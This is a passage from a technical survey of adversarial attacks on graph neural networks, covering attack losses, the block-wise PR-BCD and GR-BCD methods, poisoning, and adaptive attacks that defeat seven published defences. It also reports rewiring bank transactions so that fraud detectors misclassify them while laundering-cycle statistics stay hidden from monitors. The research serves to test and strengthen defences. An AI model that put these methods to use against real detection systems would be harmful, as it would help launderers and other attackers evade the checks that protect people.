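With a budget of 10%, replacing cross-entropy with MCE doubles the accuracy lost to greedy flipping, from 9.1 to 18.6 percentage points. The relative advantage over cross-entropy is larger when the budget is small. At 1%, MCE with greedy flipping and the tanh margin with PGD both reduce accuracy by about two and a half times as much as cross-entropy, although the difference is only about two percentage points.

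The greedy results also let us separate the effect of ignoring misclassified nodes from the effect of favouring nodes near the boundary. MCE is cross-entropy without the misclassified nodes, and leaving them out lowers accuracy by a further 9.5 points with a 10% budget. The CW loss is the margin loss without the misclassified nodes, but here leaving them out weakens the attack by 1.3 points. On Citeseer, leaving them out strengthens the cross-entropy attack by 7.4 points and weakens the margin attack by 0.2. Ignoring misclassified nodes, condition (I), therefore seems to help only if the loss also favours borderline nodes among the rest. The CW loss gives confident and borderline nodes the same weight, but this does not explain why it is slightly weaker than the plain margin loss, which also gives weight to nodes that are already misclassified.

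The best loss depends on the optimiser. Switching from PGD to greedy flipping changes the result by only 1.6 points for cross-entropy and 0.9 for the tanh margin, but by 9.5 points for MCE, so how important the optimiser appears depends on which loss an experiment uses. Because the two interact, the share of an attack's strength that comes from the loss is not fixed.

On Citeseer, the tanh margin was again the strongest loss for PGD at every budget from 1% to 25%. For greedy flipping, the tanh margin and MCE were within half a point. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) later used the tanh margin for all its attacks, including greedy flipping. The cost-weighted losses of Han and colleagues, discussed with Metattack, suggest that favouring borderline nodes can also help in poisoning attacks.

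### Defended models and large budgets

Geisler and colleagues also applied the flips they found for the ordinary GCN to other models. They concluded that their choice of loss was sound for all but a few architectures, though the exceptions follow a pattern. The table gives accuracy on Cora ML after PGD. Jaccard GCN removes links between nodes with dissimilar features. GDC and PPRGo use random walks to give nodes information from a wider neighbourhood, and Soft Median and Soft Medoid reduce the influence of neighbours that differ strongly from the rest.

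| Victim model | Cross-entropy, 10% | Tanh margin, 10% | Cross-entropy, 25% | Tanh margin, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard GCN | 72.0% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 56.0% |
| PPRGo | 73.3% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 63.2% |
| Soft Median GDC | 74.5% | 75.8% | 68.4% | 71.6% |
| Soft Median PPRGo | 76.2% | 76.9% | 69.2% | 73.9% |
| Soft Medoid GDC | 74.8% | 75.9% | 68.8% | 72.7% |

Cross-entropy is the stronger loss against all three models that use Soft Median or Soft Medoid. It also has a small lead at a budget of 5%. This is probably because the attacker chose the flips for a weaker model, the GCN. With the tanh margin, the attacker gains little by continuing once the GCN misclassifies a node, but the same flips may not be enough to mislead a more robust model. With cross-entropy, the attacker keeps pushing the node, which looks wasteful in an attack on the GCN but may make the robust model fail too when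 the flips are transferred. Attacking the defended model directly would avoid this mismatch, because the attacker would then use that model's own margins.

Greedy flipping gives a less uniform result. With a budget of 10%, the tanh margin lowered the accuracy of Soft Median GDC to 73.3% and cross-entropy lowered it to 75.3%, but the two losses were almost equal against Soft Median PPRGo. MCE was the strongest loss against the GCN in the greedy attack on Cora ML, but weaker than cross-entropy against all three robust models at this budget.

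A large budget can also change which loss is best. If the attacker can flip most of the nodes, concentrating on the easiest ones brings little benefit, and the main difficulty is flipping the confident nodes. The tanh margin gives those nodes very little weight, while the ELU margin gives them full weight and still lets the attacker push nodes past the boundary. In greedy attacks on Cora ML with a 25% budget, the ELU margin was slightly stronger than the tanh margin, but MCE was stronger than both.

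In a block-wise PGD attack on ogbn-arXiv, the ELU margin already overtook the tanh margin at a budget of about 7.5%. Geisler and colleagues point out that they attacked only the test nodes, 29% of the graph, but calculated the budget from all the edges. The budget for each attacked node was therefore about four times as large as on the small graphs. Because the same percentage of edges can give quite different budgets per attacked node, rankings of losses at that percentage may not be comparable across graphs.

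### When the loss rises faster than the error rate

A mismatch between loss and accuracy had already appeared in attacks on features. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) studied an attacker who can alter the features of only 1% of the nodes and cannot alter those of the nodes with the most links, as a fraudster might control a few ordinary accounts but no celebrity's. The attacker must choose nodes without seeing the model's parameters or predictions, then adds the same small vector to the features of each one.

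Their first method, RWCS, ranks the nodes by random walks. Let M be the matrix in which a walker at node j moves to each of its neighbours, or stays at j, with equal probability. The score of node i is

I_i = Σ_j [M^L]_ji,

which adds up the probabilities of reaching i in L steps from every node in the graph. Ma and colleagues showed that, under simplifying assumptions about the labels and the GCN, the expected rise in the loss from altering node i is approximately proportional to this score.

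Ma and colleagues then attacked a GCN on Citeseer and gradually increased the size of the feature change. Cross-entropy rose almost linearly, but accuracy soon stopped falling. They explained this by diminishing returns. If altering one node makes the model misclassify a target, altering another node near that target can still raise the loss but causes no further error.

A greedy procedure called GC-RWCS corrects the ranking. For each target, it keeps only the 30 nodes with the most influence. After choosing a node to alter, the attacker removes all the targets that node influences from later scores and excludes its direct neighbours as candidates. When the feature change was large, GC-RWCS raised the loss the least of all the methods compared but lowered accuracy the most, so ranking the methods by loss would have put them in the wrong order. When the attacker could not alter the 10% of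 nodes with the highest degrees, GC-RWCS reduced a GCN's accuracy on Citeseer from 75.1% to 65.1%, compared with 69.9% for RWCS and 71.3% for a random choice of nodes.

Geisler and colleagues call this finding largely unrelated to their own. Ma and colleagues fixed the number of altered nodes and made the feature changes stronger, so accuracy may have stopped falling because the model already misclassified nearly every node those changes could affect. They responded by spreading the altered nodes across the graph. In the structural attacks, by contrast, the attacker could still affect many correctly classified nodes but used flips on nodes the model had misclassified before the attack. Geisler and colleagues also considered the risk of wasting flips on nodes the model classifies confidently, which Ma and colleagues did not.

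GC-RWCS and MCE work differently but seem related. GC-RWCS removes targets that the model probably already misclassifies because of the attack, much as MCE drops misclassified nodes from the average. The main difference is that GC-RWCS must estimate which nodes these are from the graph alone, while MCE uses the model's predictions.

The loss that Ma and colleagues used in their derivation makes the connection closer still. Geisler and colleagues identify it with the plain margin loss, but the published formula is

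max over all classes k of z_k − z_y,

and this maximum includes the true class. The loss is therefore zero for every correctly classified node and positive only for misclassified ones. For the three nodes at 0.90, 0.55 and 0.05, the weights would be 0, 0 and 1, the exact reverse of condition (I).

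## PR-BCD: block-wise attacks on large graphs

On a large graph, PGD runs out of memory before the choice of loss matters. One dense adjacency matrix for ogbn-arXiv takes 115 GB, and an attack must store several matrices of that size. Extrapolating from smaller graphs, Geisler and colleagues estimated that PGD would need about 1 TB for ogbn-arXiv, and that similar attacks would need about a million times as much for Papers100M.

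The graphs themselves take far less memory because software usually stores only a list of the edges that exist. For ogbn-arXiv, this list takes 23 MB. It is enough to run a GCN, but an attacker also needs gradients for the edges that do not exist, and the list has no entries for them. Geisler and colleagues solved this by adding a random block of possible flips to the list and changing the block during the attack. They called the attack projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD).

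PR-BCD takes its name from a general method that Nesterov analysed in 2012, in which each step optimises only a random subset of the variables. That method alone would not solve the memory problem, because the attacker would still have to store a value for every pair of nodes changed in earlier steps. But the final attack contains at most Δ flips, so nearly all of those values will be zero by the end, and the attacker can discard unpromising ones along the way.

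### Searching with a changing block

The attacker first chooses a block size b, which must be at least as large as the budget Δ. The attack then runs as follows.

1. Draw b random pairs of nodes and give each a flip probability just above zero.
2. Run the GNN on the graph with these fractional flips included, and compute the gradient of the loss for each of the b probabilities.
3. Move the probabilities along the gradient.
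4. Project them so that they lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most Δ, as in PGD.
5. Keep the flips whose probability is still positive and replace the others with newly drawn pairs. If more than half are positive, keep only the half with the highest probabilities.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of epochs. Then stop replacing flips and fine-tune the last block with a shrinking step size.
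7. Return to the epoch with the highest loss and draw real graphs from its probabilities, as in PGD.

The probabilities start just above zero because some sparse operations delete edges with a weight of exactly zero, and the attacker would then lose the gradients for those edges. The random draw in step 1 may pick the same pair twice. Preventing duplicates is slow on a graphics card, so Geisler and colleagues dropped them after the draw. Duplicates matter little on a large graph, but drawing 1 million of the 3.9 million pairs in Cora ML leaves only about 880,000 distinct pairs.

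In the projection example from the PGD section, with four possible flips and Δ = 1, the probabilities after projection were about 0.567, 0.367, 0.067 and 0. More than half are positive, so in step 5 the attacker keeps the first two and replaces the other two with new pairs.

A new flip starts with a probability near zero, which must stay positive after the next projection subtracts the same amount η from every probability. Once the budget is fully used, η is roughly the average gradient step among the flips that remain positive. A new flip therefore stays in the block only if its gradient exceeds roughly the average for the flips already there.

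PR-BCD needs memory proportional to the block size b, in addition to what the GNN itself uses, and its time per epoch grows as b log b. If the block contains every pair and the attacker never replaces any, PR-BCD becomes ordinary PGD.

### The greedy version

Greedy randomised block coordinate descent (GR-BCD) applies the same idea to greedy gradient flipping. In each epoch the attacker draws a new block, computes its gradients and immediately flips the pairs with the largest ones. Ordinary greedy flipping makes only one flip per gradient computation, while GR-BCD can make several, following a schedule that adds up to Δ. Geisler and colleagues spread the budget evenly over 500 epochs, so a 10% budget means one or two flips per epoch on Cora ML and about 233 on ogbn-arXiv.

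GR-BCD has no step size to tune and no separate fine-tuning stage. The block only has to be as large as the number of flips in one epoch, so the attack can run with less memory than PR-BCD. The drawback is that the attack rarely reverses a flip, because the same node pair would have to appear in a later block and have one of the largest gradients there.

### How much of the graph the attacker sees

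The table shows the blocks that Geisler and colleagues used for global attacks. The last column is the share of all possible flips that fits in one block.

| Dataset | Dense matrix | Edge list | Block size | Share of possible flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 32 MB | 0.3 MB | 1 million | 25% |
| PubMed | 1.56 GB | 1.8 MB | 2.5 million | 1.3% |
| ogbn-arXiv | 115 GB | 23 MB | 10 million | 0.07% |
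| Products | 24 TB | 2.5 GB | 10 million | 0.0003% |

The attacks ran for 500 epochs, with the last 100 used for fine-tuning. On ogbn-arXiv, which has 14.3 billion node pairs, 400 blocks of 10 million pairs would cover at most 27.9% of the total, even if every block were entirely new. If half of each block carried over, they would cover about 14%. A block of 3 million pairs is about 0.02% of the total, and 400 entirely new blocks of that size would cover at most 8.4%. On Products, 400 blocks of 10 million pairs would cover at most 0.13%.

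The attack can still succeed without the best flips, because the attacker only needs enough good ones. A 10% budget on ogbn-arXiv is 116,624 flips. If we could rank all pairs by the damage that flipping them would do, the top 0.01% would be 1.4 million pairs. An attacker who sees a random 14% of all pairs would see about 200,000 of these, more than the budget allows. This calculation ignores interactions between flips, but it shows why the attacker can skip most pairs. Individual nodes also have many possible partners, with an average of 118 per node in one block.

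A block of 10 million node pairs from ogbn-arXiv contains only about 800 existing edges, so the attacker chooses almost entirely among edge additions rather than deletions.

Geisler and colleagues tested different block sizes with the tanh margin and a 10% budget, using 50 epochs with changing blocks and 250 for fine-tuning. On small graphs, PR-BCD did about as well as dense PGD over a wide range of block sizes, and sometimes better. Block size mattered more on larger graphs. They also ran smaller blocks for proportionally more epochs and found that this could strengthen the attack. They took this as a sign that the attacker keeps harmful flips while the rest of the block changes.

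Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, found a similar pattern on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed with a 5% budget and 125 iterations. Very small blocks weakened the attack, but enlarging the block helped less and less once it covered a large part of the adjacency matrix. Neither experiment compared the block-wise attack with a dense attack of the same kind on a graph where the block covered only a tiny share of the node pairs. It is therefore unknown how much weaker the attack on Products is because its block covers only 0.13% of the pairs.

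### Results on small and large graphs

The next table gives the accuracy of a GCN after an attack with a budget of 10% of the edges. The greedy attacks maximise masked cross-entropy (MCE), while PGD and PR-BCD maximise the tanh margin. A dash means the dense attack did not fit in memory.

| Dataset | No attack | DICE | Greedy, dense | GR-BCD | PGD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 82.7% | 80.9% | 64.1% | 62.2% | 66.2% | 64.5% |
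| Citeseer | 71.6% | 70.2% | 57.4% | 55.0% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| PubMed | 78.1% | 75.1% | – | 59.2% | – | 62.0% |
| ogbn-arXiv | 70.6% | 67.1% | – | 29.2% | – | 23.5% |
| Products | 75.1% | 68.8% | – | 53.8% | – | 46.5% |

On Cora ML and Citeseer, the block-wise attacks were stronger than their dense versions by 1.7 to 2.6 points. Geisler and colleagues describe the two versions as equally strong and do not explain why considering fewer flips at a time should help. PR-BCD may benefit because fewer flips share the budget in each projection, but GR-BCD improved by a similar amount without a projection.

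GR-BCD did more damage than PR-BCD on the three smaller graphs, and PR-BCD did more on the two larger ones, by 5.7 and 7.3 points. Because the two attacks use different losses, these results do not show which optimiser is better. The size of the greedy steps may also matter, since on Products GR-BCD has to make about 12,000 flips per epoch from a single gradient, which cannot account for how those flips affect one another.

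With a budget of about 2% of the edges, PR-BCD reduced accuracy on Products to below 60%, roughly the level of a network that ignores the links. This budget is 1.2 million flips, or one for every two nodes, in a graph where the average node has about 50 links. Larger budgets added less, with accuracy falling to 49.5% at 5% of the edges and 46.5% at 10%. One reason may be the block size. A 10% budget uses 6.2 million of the 10 million flips in the block, so the attacker can't be very selective.

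Geisler and colleagues suggested that larger graphs may be more fragile. PR-BCD with a 10% budget removed 22% of the GCN's original accuracy on Cora ML, 67% on ogbn-arXiv and 38% on Products. But the GCN lost much less accuracy on Products than on ogbn-arXiv, even though Products has about 14 times as many nodes. The graphs also differ in their features and in the share of nodes under attack, so these three results are weak evidence that size affects fragility.

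The attack on ogbn-arXiv needed 4.3 GB of GPU memory, compared with an estimated 1 TB for PGD. Geisler and colleagues state that training the GCN and running all 500 epochs of the attack took less than two minutes in total, but their detailed measurements give 1.55 seconds per epoch, or 13 minutes for the attack alone. They explain that the detailed figures include preprocessing and postprocessing and call them slightly more pessimistic, although the difference is more than sixfold. Either time is short for a graph of this size. PyTorch Geometric, a widely used GNN library, includes maintained versions of both PR-BCD and GR-BCD.

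PR-BCD does not reduce the memory the victim model needs. Training a three-layer GCN on Products takes almost 30 GB, and the attack needs more memory to compute gradients for the edges. Geisler and colleagues used checkpointing to fit the attack on a 32 GB GPU. Checkpointing discards some intermediate results and recomputes them during the gradient calculation.

### A targeted attack on 111 million nodes

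For still larger graphs, Geisler and colleagues attacked PPRGo one node at a time. PPRGo avoids repeated message passing. It encodes the features of each node separately with a neural network and then takes a single weighted sum over the nodes most relevant to the target. The weights are personalised PageRank scores, which come from a random walk that starts at the target. At every node, the walk stops with probability α and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. The score Π_ij is the probability that a walk from node i stops at node j. If T = D⁻¹A holds the probabilities of moving from one node to another, with D the diagonal matrix of node degrees, then

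Π = α ( I − (1 − α) T )⁻¹.

The attacker changes only the target's own links, and only in one direction, so only row i of T changes. Let δ be the new row minus the old one. Computing a new inverse would be far too expensive, but the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the effect of such a rank-one change from the old inverse. The target's new scores are

Π_i + c · δΠ, where c = (1 − α) Π_ii / ( α − (1 − α) δΠ_:i ).

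Here Π_:i is the column of scores for walks that stop at i. (The paper's definition of the update omits a necessary factor of −(1 − α).) The product δΠ is the average score row of the target's new neighbours minus the average for its old neighbours.

In the six-paper graph, paper 1 links only to paper 2, and walks from it never reach paper 5 or 6. If α = ½ and the attacker adds a one-way link from paper 1 to paper 5, δ is −½ for paper 2 and +½ for paper 5. The old scores are Π₁₁ = 0.552 and Π₂₁ = 0.103, which gives c = 0.525. Walks from paper 5 always stop at paper 5 or 6, while walks from paper 2 never do. The combined weight of papers 5 and 6, the two neural-network papers, in the prediction for paper 1 therefore rises from zero to 0.525 × ½ = 0.262.

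The formula also works for fractional links and is differentiable, so the attacker can optimise the flips with PR-BCD directly against PPRGo. The loss is the plain logit margin, as in Nettack. The block contains b possible partners for the target instead of b pairs from the whole graph.

A full matrix Π would again have n² entries, but PPRGo keeps only the k largest scores in each row. Computing δΠ then requires about b rows of k entries each. The total memory for the attack and the model grows with b · k and does not depend on the size of the graph. After the attack, Geisler and colleagues recalculated the target's scores on the altered graph and found that the approximation usually made a negligible difference.

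On Papers100M, the attack ran for 30 epochs and considered a block of 2,500 possible neighbours for the target at a time, so it covered at most 75,000 of the 111 million nodes, or 0.07%. With a budget equal to a quarter of the target's links, it changed the prediction for 37 of 40 targets. It used less than 3 GB of GPU memory and took about 15 seconds per epoch, or seven minutes per target. When PPRGo used Soft Median as a defence, the same budget changed only 13 of 40 predictions.

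PPRGo was much harder to mislead on small graphs. Attacks with the same relative budget succeeded for 86% of targets on Products but only 32% on Cora ML. A large graph offers more nodes to connect to each target, which could make a very damaging connection easier to find, but the graphs differ in other ways too. Geisler and colleagues left the cause to future work.

### Comparison with Nettack and SGA

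Nettack was too slow for the large graphs, so the comparison with it used Cora ML and Citeseer. The column headings show the budget as a percentage of the target's number of links, and each entry is the share of targets whose prediction changed.

| Victim | PR-BCD, 25% | Nettack, 25% | PR-BCD, 50% | Nettack, 50% | PR-BCD, 100% | Nettack, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora ML | 37.5% | 36.7% | 64.2% | 53.3% | 95.8% | 91.7% |
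| GCN, Citeseer | 41.7% | 42.5% | 65.8% | 66.7% | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| PPRGo, Cora ML | 31.7% | 25.8% | 42.5% | 35.8% | 58.3% | 47.5% |
| PPRGo, Citeseer | 33.3% | 30.0% | 49.2% | 43.3% | 60.0% | 60.8% |

Geisler and colleagues attribute PR-BCD's lead over Nettack to Nettack's linear surrogate model. The results fit this explanation for PPRGo, which differs more from the surrogate than a GCN does. But Nettack was ahead against the GCN on Citeseer at every budget, by only about one target in 120, so the surrogate seems to weaken the attack little there.

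Li and colleagues designed the SGA attack for larger graphs. It chooses which edges to flip by attacking a simplified graph convolution (SGC), a linear model that with two layers is identical to Nettack's surrogate. SGA saves memory by searching only a small subgraph. The attacker may delete edges within the target's receptive field, but may add edges only to a few promising nodes from the class that the model considers second most likely for the target.

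PR-BCD changed more predictions than SGA in all 18 evasion comparisons, which covered Cora ML, Citeseer and ogbn-arXiv. On ogbn-arXiv, with a budget of 25% of the target's links, PR-BCD succeeded for 92% of targets against a GCN, while SGA succeeded for 58%. Against an SGC, the same kind of model as SGA's surrogate, the figures were 91% and 83%. Most of SGA's disadvantage against the GCN therefore seems to come from its surrogate. The rest may come from its restricted search, as Geisler and colleagues suggest, although the attacks also use different optimisers.

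Retraining the victim on the altered graph reduced PR-BCD's advantage on the small graphs. On Citeseer with a 50% budget, PR-BCD led by 66% to 50% against the fixed GCN but only by 78% to 76% after retraining. SGA was slightly ahead in four of the 18 poisoning comparisons. A plausible reason is that PR-BCD had fitted its flips to weights that the retrained model no longer used.

SGA also needs more memory as the number of message-passing steps increases, because the neighbourhood of a well-connected node can include much of the graph after a few steps. On Products, SGA sometimes needed more than 11 GB with three steps and typically more than 32 GB with four.

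### Poisoning in blocks

The attacks above optimise flips for a trained model. To poison a model, an attacker can combine blocks with the meta-gradients of Metattack. Mujkanovic and colleagues had already used meta-gradients with PGD. Erdogan and colleagues replaced PGD with PR-BCD, so the attacker differentiates through training with respect to only the flips in the current block rather than every pair of nodes.

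They used this to study what they call a symbiotic attack, in which the attacker can change the graph both before and after training. The attacker knows the architecture but can only query the trained model, and both stages share one budget. The sequential version splits the budget evenly between poisoning and evasion. In the joint version, each poisoning step includes a trial evasion attack, and the poisoning loss measures how badly the trained model does on the resulting graph. The attacker therefore chooses poisoning flips that make the later evasion easier. The joint version is slower because it repeats the inner attack many times, which makes an efficient method such as PR-BCD more useful.

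The table shows the accuracy of a GCN under attacks with a budget of 5% of the edges, averaged over ten runs. The models trained on 20 labelled nodes per class, and the attacks targeted a test set of 10% of the nodes. For the symbiotic attack, Erdogan and colleagues report whichever version worked better.

| Dataset | No attack | Evasion | Poisoning | Symbiotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 78% | 41% | 46% | 35% |
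| Citeseer | 68% | 41% | 40% | 38% |
| PubMed | 78% | 41% | 12% | 3% |
| Cora, inductive | 75% | 42% | 68% | 30% |
| Citeseer, inductive | 67% | 41% | 62% | 33% |

Accuracy on PubMed falls below the 33% that random guessing among its three classes would give, so the poisoned model must have learned to be systematically wrong. Erdogan and colleagues point to the small number of labels. PubMed has only 60 labelled nodes in this set-up, while half of a 5% budget is about 1,100 flips, or 18 for every labelled node. An attacker can use these flips to change almost everything the model learns about the three classes.

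In the inductive setting, poisoning alone had little effect. The symbiotic attack, which combines poisoning with evasion, was still stronger than evasion with the full budget when it spent half its budget on poisoning. But against a graph attention network on Cora, evasion alone lowered accuracy to 22%, while the symbiotic attack lowered it only to 29%.

These attacks look stronger than those of Geisler and colleagues, whose PR-BCD lowered accuracy on PubMed only to 68.6% with the same 5% budget. The number of attacked nodes probably explains much of the gap. A test set of 10% of PubMed has 1,972 nodes, so the attacker has more than one flip per test node. When Erdogan and colleagues enlarged the test set, evasion became considerably harder on all three graphs. Poisoning and symbiotic attacks weakened much less, especially on PubMed, because the same few labelled nodes influence the predictions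 however many test nodes there are.

### Blocks of transactions and accounts

Heijmans and colleagues adapted PR-BCD to multigraphs, which are networks where two nodes can have several edges between them. Bank transactions are an example, since one account may pay another many times. An adjacency matrix has only one entry for each ordered pair of accounts, so it cannot represent a change to just one of several payments. The team instead used an incidence matrix, with a row for every account and a column for every transaction. Each column contains −1 in the sender's row and +1 in the receiver's row.

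The attacker sends existing transactions to different receivers, without adding or removing any. Transaction j is rewired with probability p_j, and if it is, its new receiver is account i with probability Q_ji. During the search, the original receiver has weight 1 − p_j and every other possible receiver i has weight p_j · Q_ji. The projection only has to keep the sum of the rewiring probabilities at or below Δ, because a softmax already makes each transaction's receiver probabilities sum to one.

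The number of variables is now the number of transactions times the number of accounts. The smallest banking dataset in the experiments has 5.1 million transactions and 515,000 accounts, which would give 2.6 trillion variables. Heijmans and colleagues therefore sampled both transactions and receivers, drawing b_E transactions and b_V possible receivers for each. When at least half of the rewiring probabilities are positive, the attacker replaces the 50% of transactions with the lowest probabilities and draws new receivers for the replacements.

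Some of their tasks also required a new loss. In a synthetic test, each account has 11 yes-or-no labels, such as whether it belongs to a cycle of four transactions. The tanh margin compares the true class with the strongest wrong one, which makes no sense when several labels can be true at once. For N accounts and C labels, the attacker instead minimises

L = (1/NC) · Σ_i Σ_c σ( (2y_ic − 1) · z_ic ),

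where z_ic is the logit for label c of account i, y_ic is 1 if the label applies and 0 if it does not, and σ is the sigmoid function. Each term is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so this is the same quantity that GraD minimises, applied to one label at a time, and it likewise favours answers near the decision boundary.

The synthetic graphs have 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 transactions. Rewiring 10% of the transactions reduced the average PR-AUC over the 11 labels from 99% to 80%. The PR-AUC for cycles of five and six transactions fell from almost perfect to below 60%, but the attack could not affect an account's number of outgoing transactions, because rewiring never changes the sender.

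An attacker may also want to hide the changes from someone who monitors the network. Heijmans and colleagues added a penalty for changing the number of directed cycles of length two and three, which are common in money laundering. A small penalty removed most of the change in these counts and raised PR-AUC under attack by less than one point. Larger penalties mainly weakened the attack. They acknowledge that these results don't show whether the attack would evade a monitor that tracks other statistics.

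In the main banking experiments, the attacker could rewire only illicit transactions, and only to accounts that already took part in laundering. PR-BCD maximised the tanh margin because each transaction is either licit or illicit. It reduced PR-AUC by up to a fifth when it rewired half of the illicit transactions, but by less than 5% when it rewired 5% of them or fewer. Random rewiring under the same rules did much less damage. These results do not test block sampling, because even the larger of the two test sets, with 1,611 illicit transactions and 6,357 criminal accounts, was small enough for a single block to hold every permitted change.

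A separate experiment did use changing blocks. The attacker could redirect any transaction to any account, with 512 possible receivers per transaction and up to 1.3 million transactions in a block. With a budget of 10% of all transactions, PR-BCD reduced PR-AUC by 39% to 70%, depending on the dataset. Random rewiring reduced it by 19% to 64%, and on the two largest datasets it came within six percentage points of PR-BCD. The gap may be small there because 512 receivers are only 0.025% of the two million accounts in those datasets. The use of cross-entropy instead of the tanh margin may also have contributed, as may the budget, which was so large that random changes already caused most of the drop in PR-AUC.

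## Fitting the attack to defended models and graph transformers

A defended model is a GNN whose designers have changed the graph, the architecture or the training to make attacks less effective. Researchers usually tested such models with transfer attacks, in which the attacker chooses edge flips for an undefended GCN and applies them to the defended model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and chooses the flips for the defended model. Mujkanovic and colleagues used both kinds of attack in their study of seven defences.

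The six-paper graph shows how a transfer attack can fail for a trivial reason. Before the model runs, Jaccard-GCN divides the number of words that two linked papers share by the number that occur in either, and removes the link if the result is below a threshold. Papers 2 and 5 share no words, so if an attacker links them, the filter removes the link and the flip has no effect. Papers 1 and 5 share one word out of two, so a link between them passes the filter at any threshold below 0.5. An attacker who knows about the filter only has to search the links that pass it. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour to get a first version of this attack working.

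Many defences have this weakness because their designers studied the flips of a single attack, often Nettack, and built a filter against what those flips had in common. Transfer attacks still matter for security because a real attacker may know nothing about the defence. But they give a looser upper bound on worst-case accuracy, the quantity a defender wants to know.

### Seven defences and how to attack them

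Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories. Before running any experiments, they selected seven that covered the main categories, mostly by number of citations. They left out adversarial training, which a later section covers. The table shows the main change they made to the attack for each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Change to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes links between nodes with dissimilar features | Search only among links that pass the filter |
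| SVD-GCN | Simplifies the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation | Weight each flip by how much of it survives |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner adjacency matrix along with the GNN | Attack several models trained from different random seeds |
| GNNGuard | Reduces the weight of links between dissimilar nodes in every layer | Keep gradients for links below the filter's threshold |
| RGCN | Represents nodes as Gaussian distributions and plays down uncertain features | Use ordinary gradients |
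| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered features and rewards consistent predictions | Fix the random seed when poisoning |
| Soft Median GDC | Reduces the influence of neighbours that differ from the rest | Compute distances to all nodes, not only neighbours |

Most of these changes deal with missing or unstable gradients. A threshold, for example, gives a zero gradient for every link it removes, so the attacker can't tell whether a larger change would help. During the search, the attacker replaces such a step with a smoother one or leaves it out, but the final test uses the complete defence. A poor replacement can therefore weaken the attack, but it can't make the defence look less robust than it is.

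SVD-GCN took about three days. This defence keeps only the largest singular values of the adjacency matrix and their vectors, because Nettack's flips mostly affect the part that it discards. Differentiating through the decomposition gives very unstable gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore approximated the effect of a change δA as

LR(A + δA) ≈ LR(A) + δA ∘ W, where W_uv = (P_uu + P_vv) / 2.

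LR is the low-rank approximation, ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and P projects onto the space of the leading eigenvectors of A. P_uu lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of a change involving node u survives the approximation. A flip between nodes with values of 0.9 and 0.7 counts at 80% of its size, while a flip between two nodes with values of 0.1 counts at 10%. The attacker can therefore avoid flips that the defence would mostly erase. Links to nodes that already had many links were particularly effective.

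This attack pushed SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora ML below 24% with a budget of only 2% of the edges. When Geisler and colleagues transferred PR-BCD's flips from a GCN, the same defence still had 72.4% accuracy at a budget of 10%. The two experiments used different training sets, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

Mujkanovic and colleagues also replaced the cross-entropy loss. They used the logit margin for single targets and mostly the tanh margin or the probability margin for global attacks. PGD was usually the strongest optimiser for global evasion.

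The most effective attack on single targets was a greedy brute-force search. It runs the defended model once for every possible flip that involves the target or one of its neighbours, makes the best flip, and repeats. It can be used against any defence because it needs only the model's outputs, not gradients. But it takes a lot of computation. On Cora ML, which has about 2,500 nodes, a target with four links has roughly 12,000 possible flips to test at each step.

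### Meta-PGD

For poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues combined Metattack's gradients with PGD's search. Let θ_T(p) be the weights after T training steps on the graph with flip probabilities p. Each step of Meta-PGD is

a = p + α · d/dp L( θ_T(p), p ), then p = the allowed point closest to a.

Meta-PGD uses Metattack's meta-gradient as the derivative, but the attacker does not have to commit to one flip at a time. At the end, the attacker draws 100 graphs within the budget and keeps the one with the highest attack loss. Meta-PGD was often stronger than Metattack, and both usually did more damage than poisoning with flips from an evasion attack.

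The search is harder to run than ordinary PGD. It sometimes failed to converge when all probabilities started at zero, so Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed it to start from flips found for another model. Against GRAND, they had to start from an attack on ProGNN, because flips found for a GCN did not lead to a strong enough attack. They also limited the size of the gradients and used a base learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1.

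Against ProGNN, flips found by an evasion attack worked for poisoning only if the victim trained from the same random seed as the attacker's model. The attacker avoided this by training several models from different seeds and picking one at random for each PGD step. Leaving out the term that encourages a low-rank matrix made training take much less computation and did not weaken the attack.

### How far measured robustness fell

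The main experiments used Cora ML and Citeseer. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges, and attacks on a single target could change up to twice as many edges as the target had. Mujkanovic and colleagues tried several attacks at each budget and kept the strongest. Many defences did poorly with their published settings, so the team also tuned them to be more robust without losing accuracy on the clean graph, which makes the negative results more convincing.

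To summarise a global attack over all budgets, they plotted accuracy against budget and measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores the links. They measured only up to the budget where the two met, since beyond that point the model's owner would do better to discard the graph. For single targets they used the ordinary area under the curve. Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average compared with transfer attacks.

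A 40% smaller area does not mean that accuracy drops by 40 percentage points. Suppose a model starts at 80% accuracy and a network without links reaches 60%. If a transfer attack lowers the model's accuracy steadily to 60% at a budget of 10%, and an adaptive attack does so at a budget of 6%, the area between the model's accuracy curve and the 60% line is 40% smaller under the adaptive attack. At a budget of 5%, the model's accuracy would be 70% under the transfer attack and about 63% under the adaptive one.

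Nearly half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well as it. GRAND and the Soft Median defence kept an advantage in some settings, but it was smaller than their designers had reported. GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora ML, so its advantage depends on the graph.

Part of the 40% drop may come from a better optimiser rather than from knowing the defence. For single targets, the transfer attack was always Nettack, while the adaptive attacker could also use PGD and the brute-force search. The global comparison better isolates the effect of that knowledge, because there the transfer attack was also the strongest of several methods.

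Mujkanovic and colleagues provide more direct evidence from Cora ML. They took the strongest global attack on each of the eight models, including the GCN, and tested it on all the others, for both poisoning and evasion. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and setting, the most damaging attack was the one designed for that model. Flips designed for ProGNN transferred particularly well to other models. The researchers published the altered graphs as a quick first test for new defences, but SVD-GCN would partly pass this test if the collection left out the flips designed for it.

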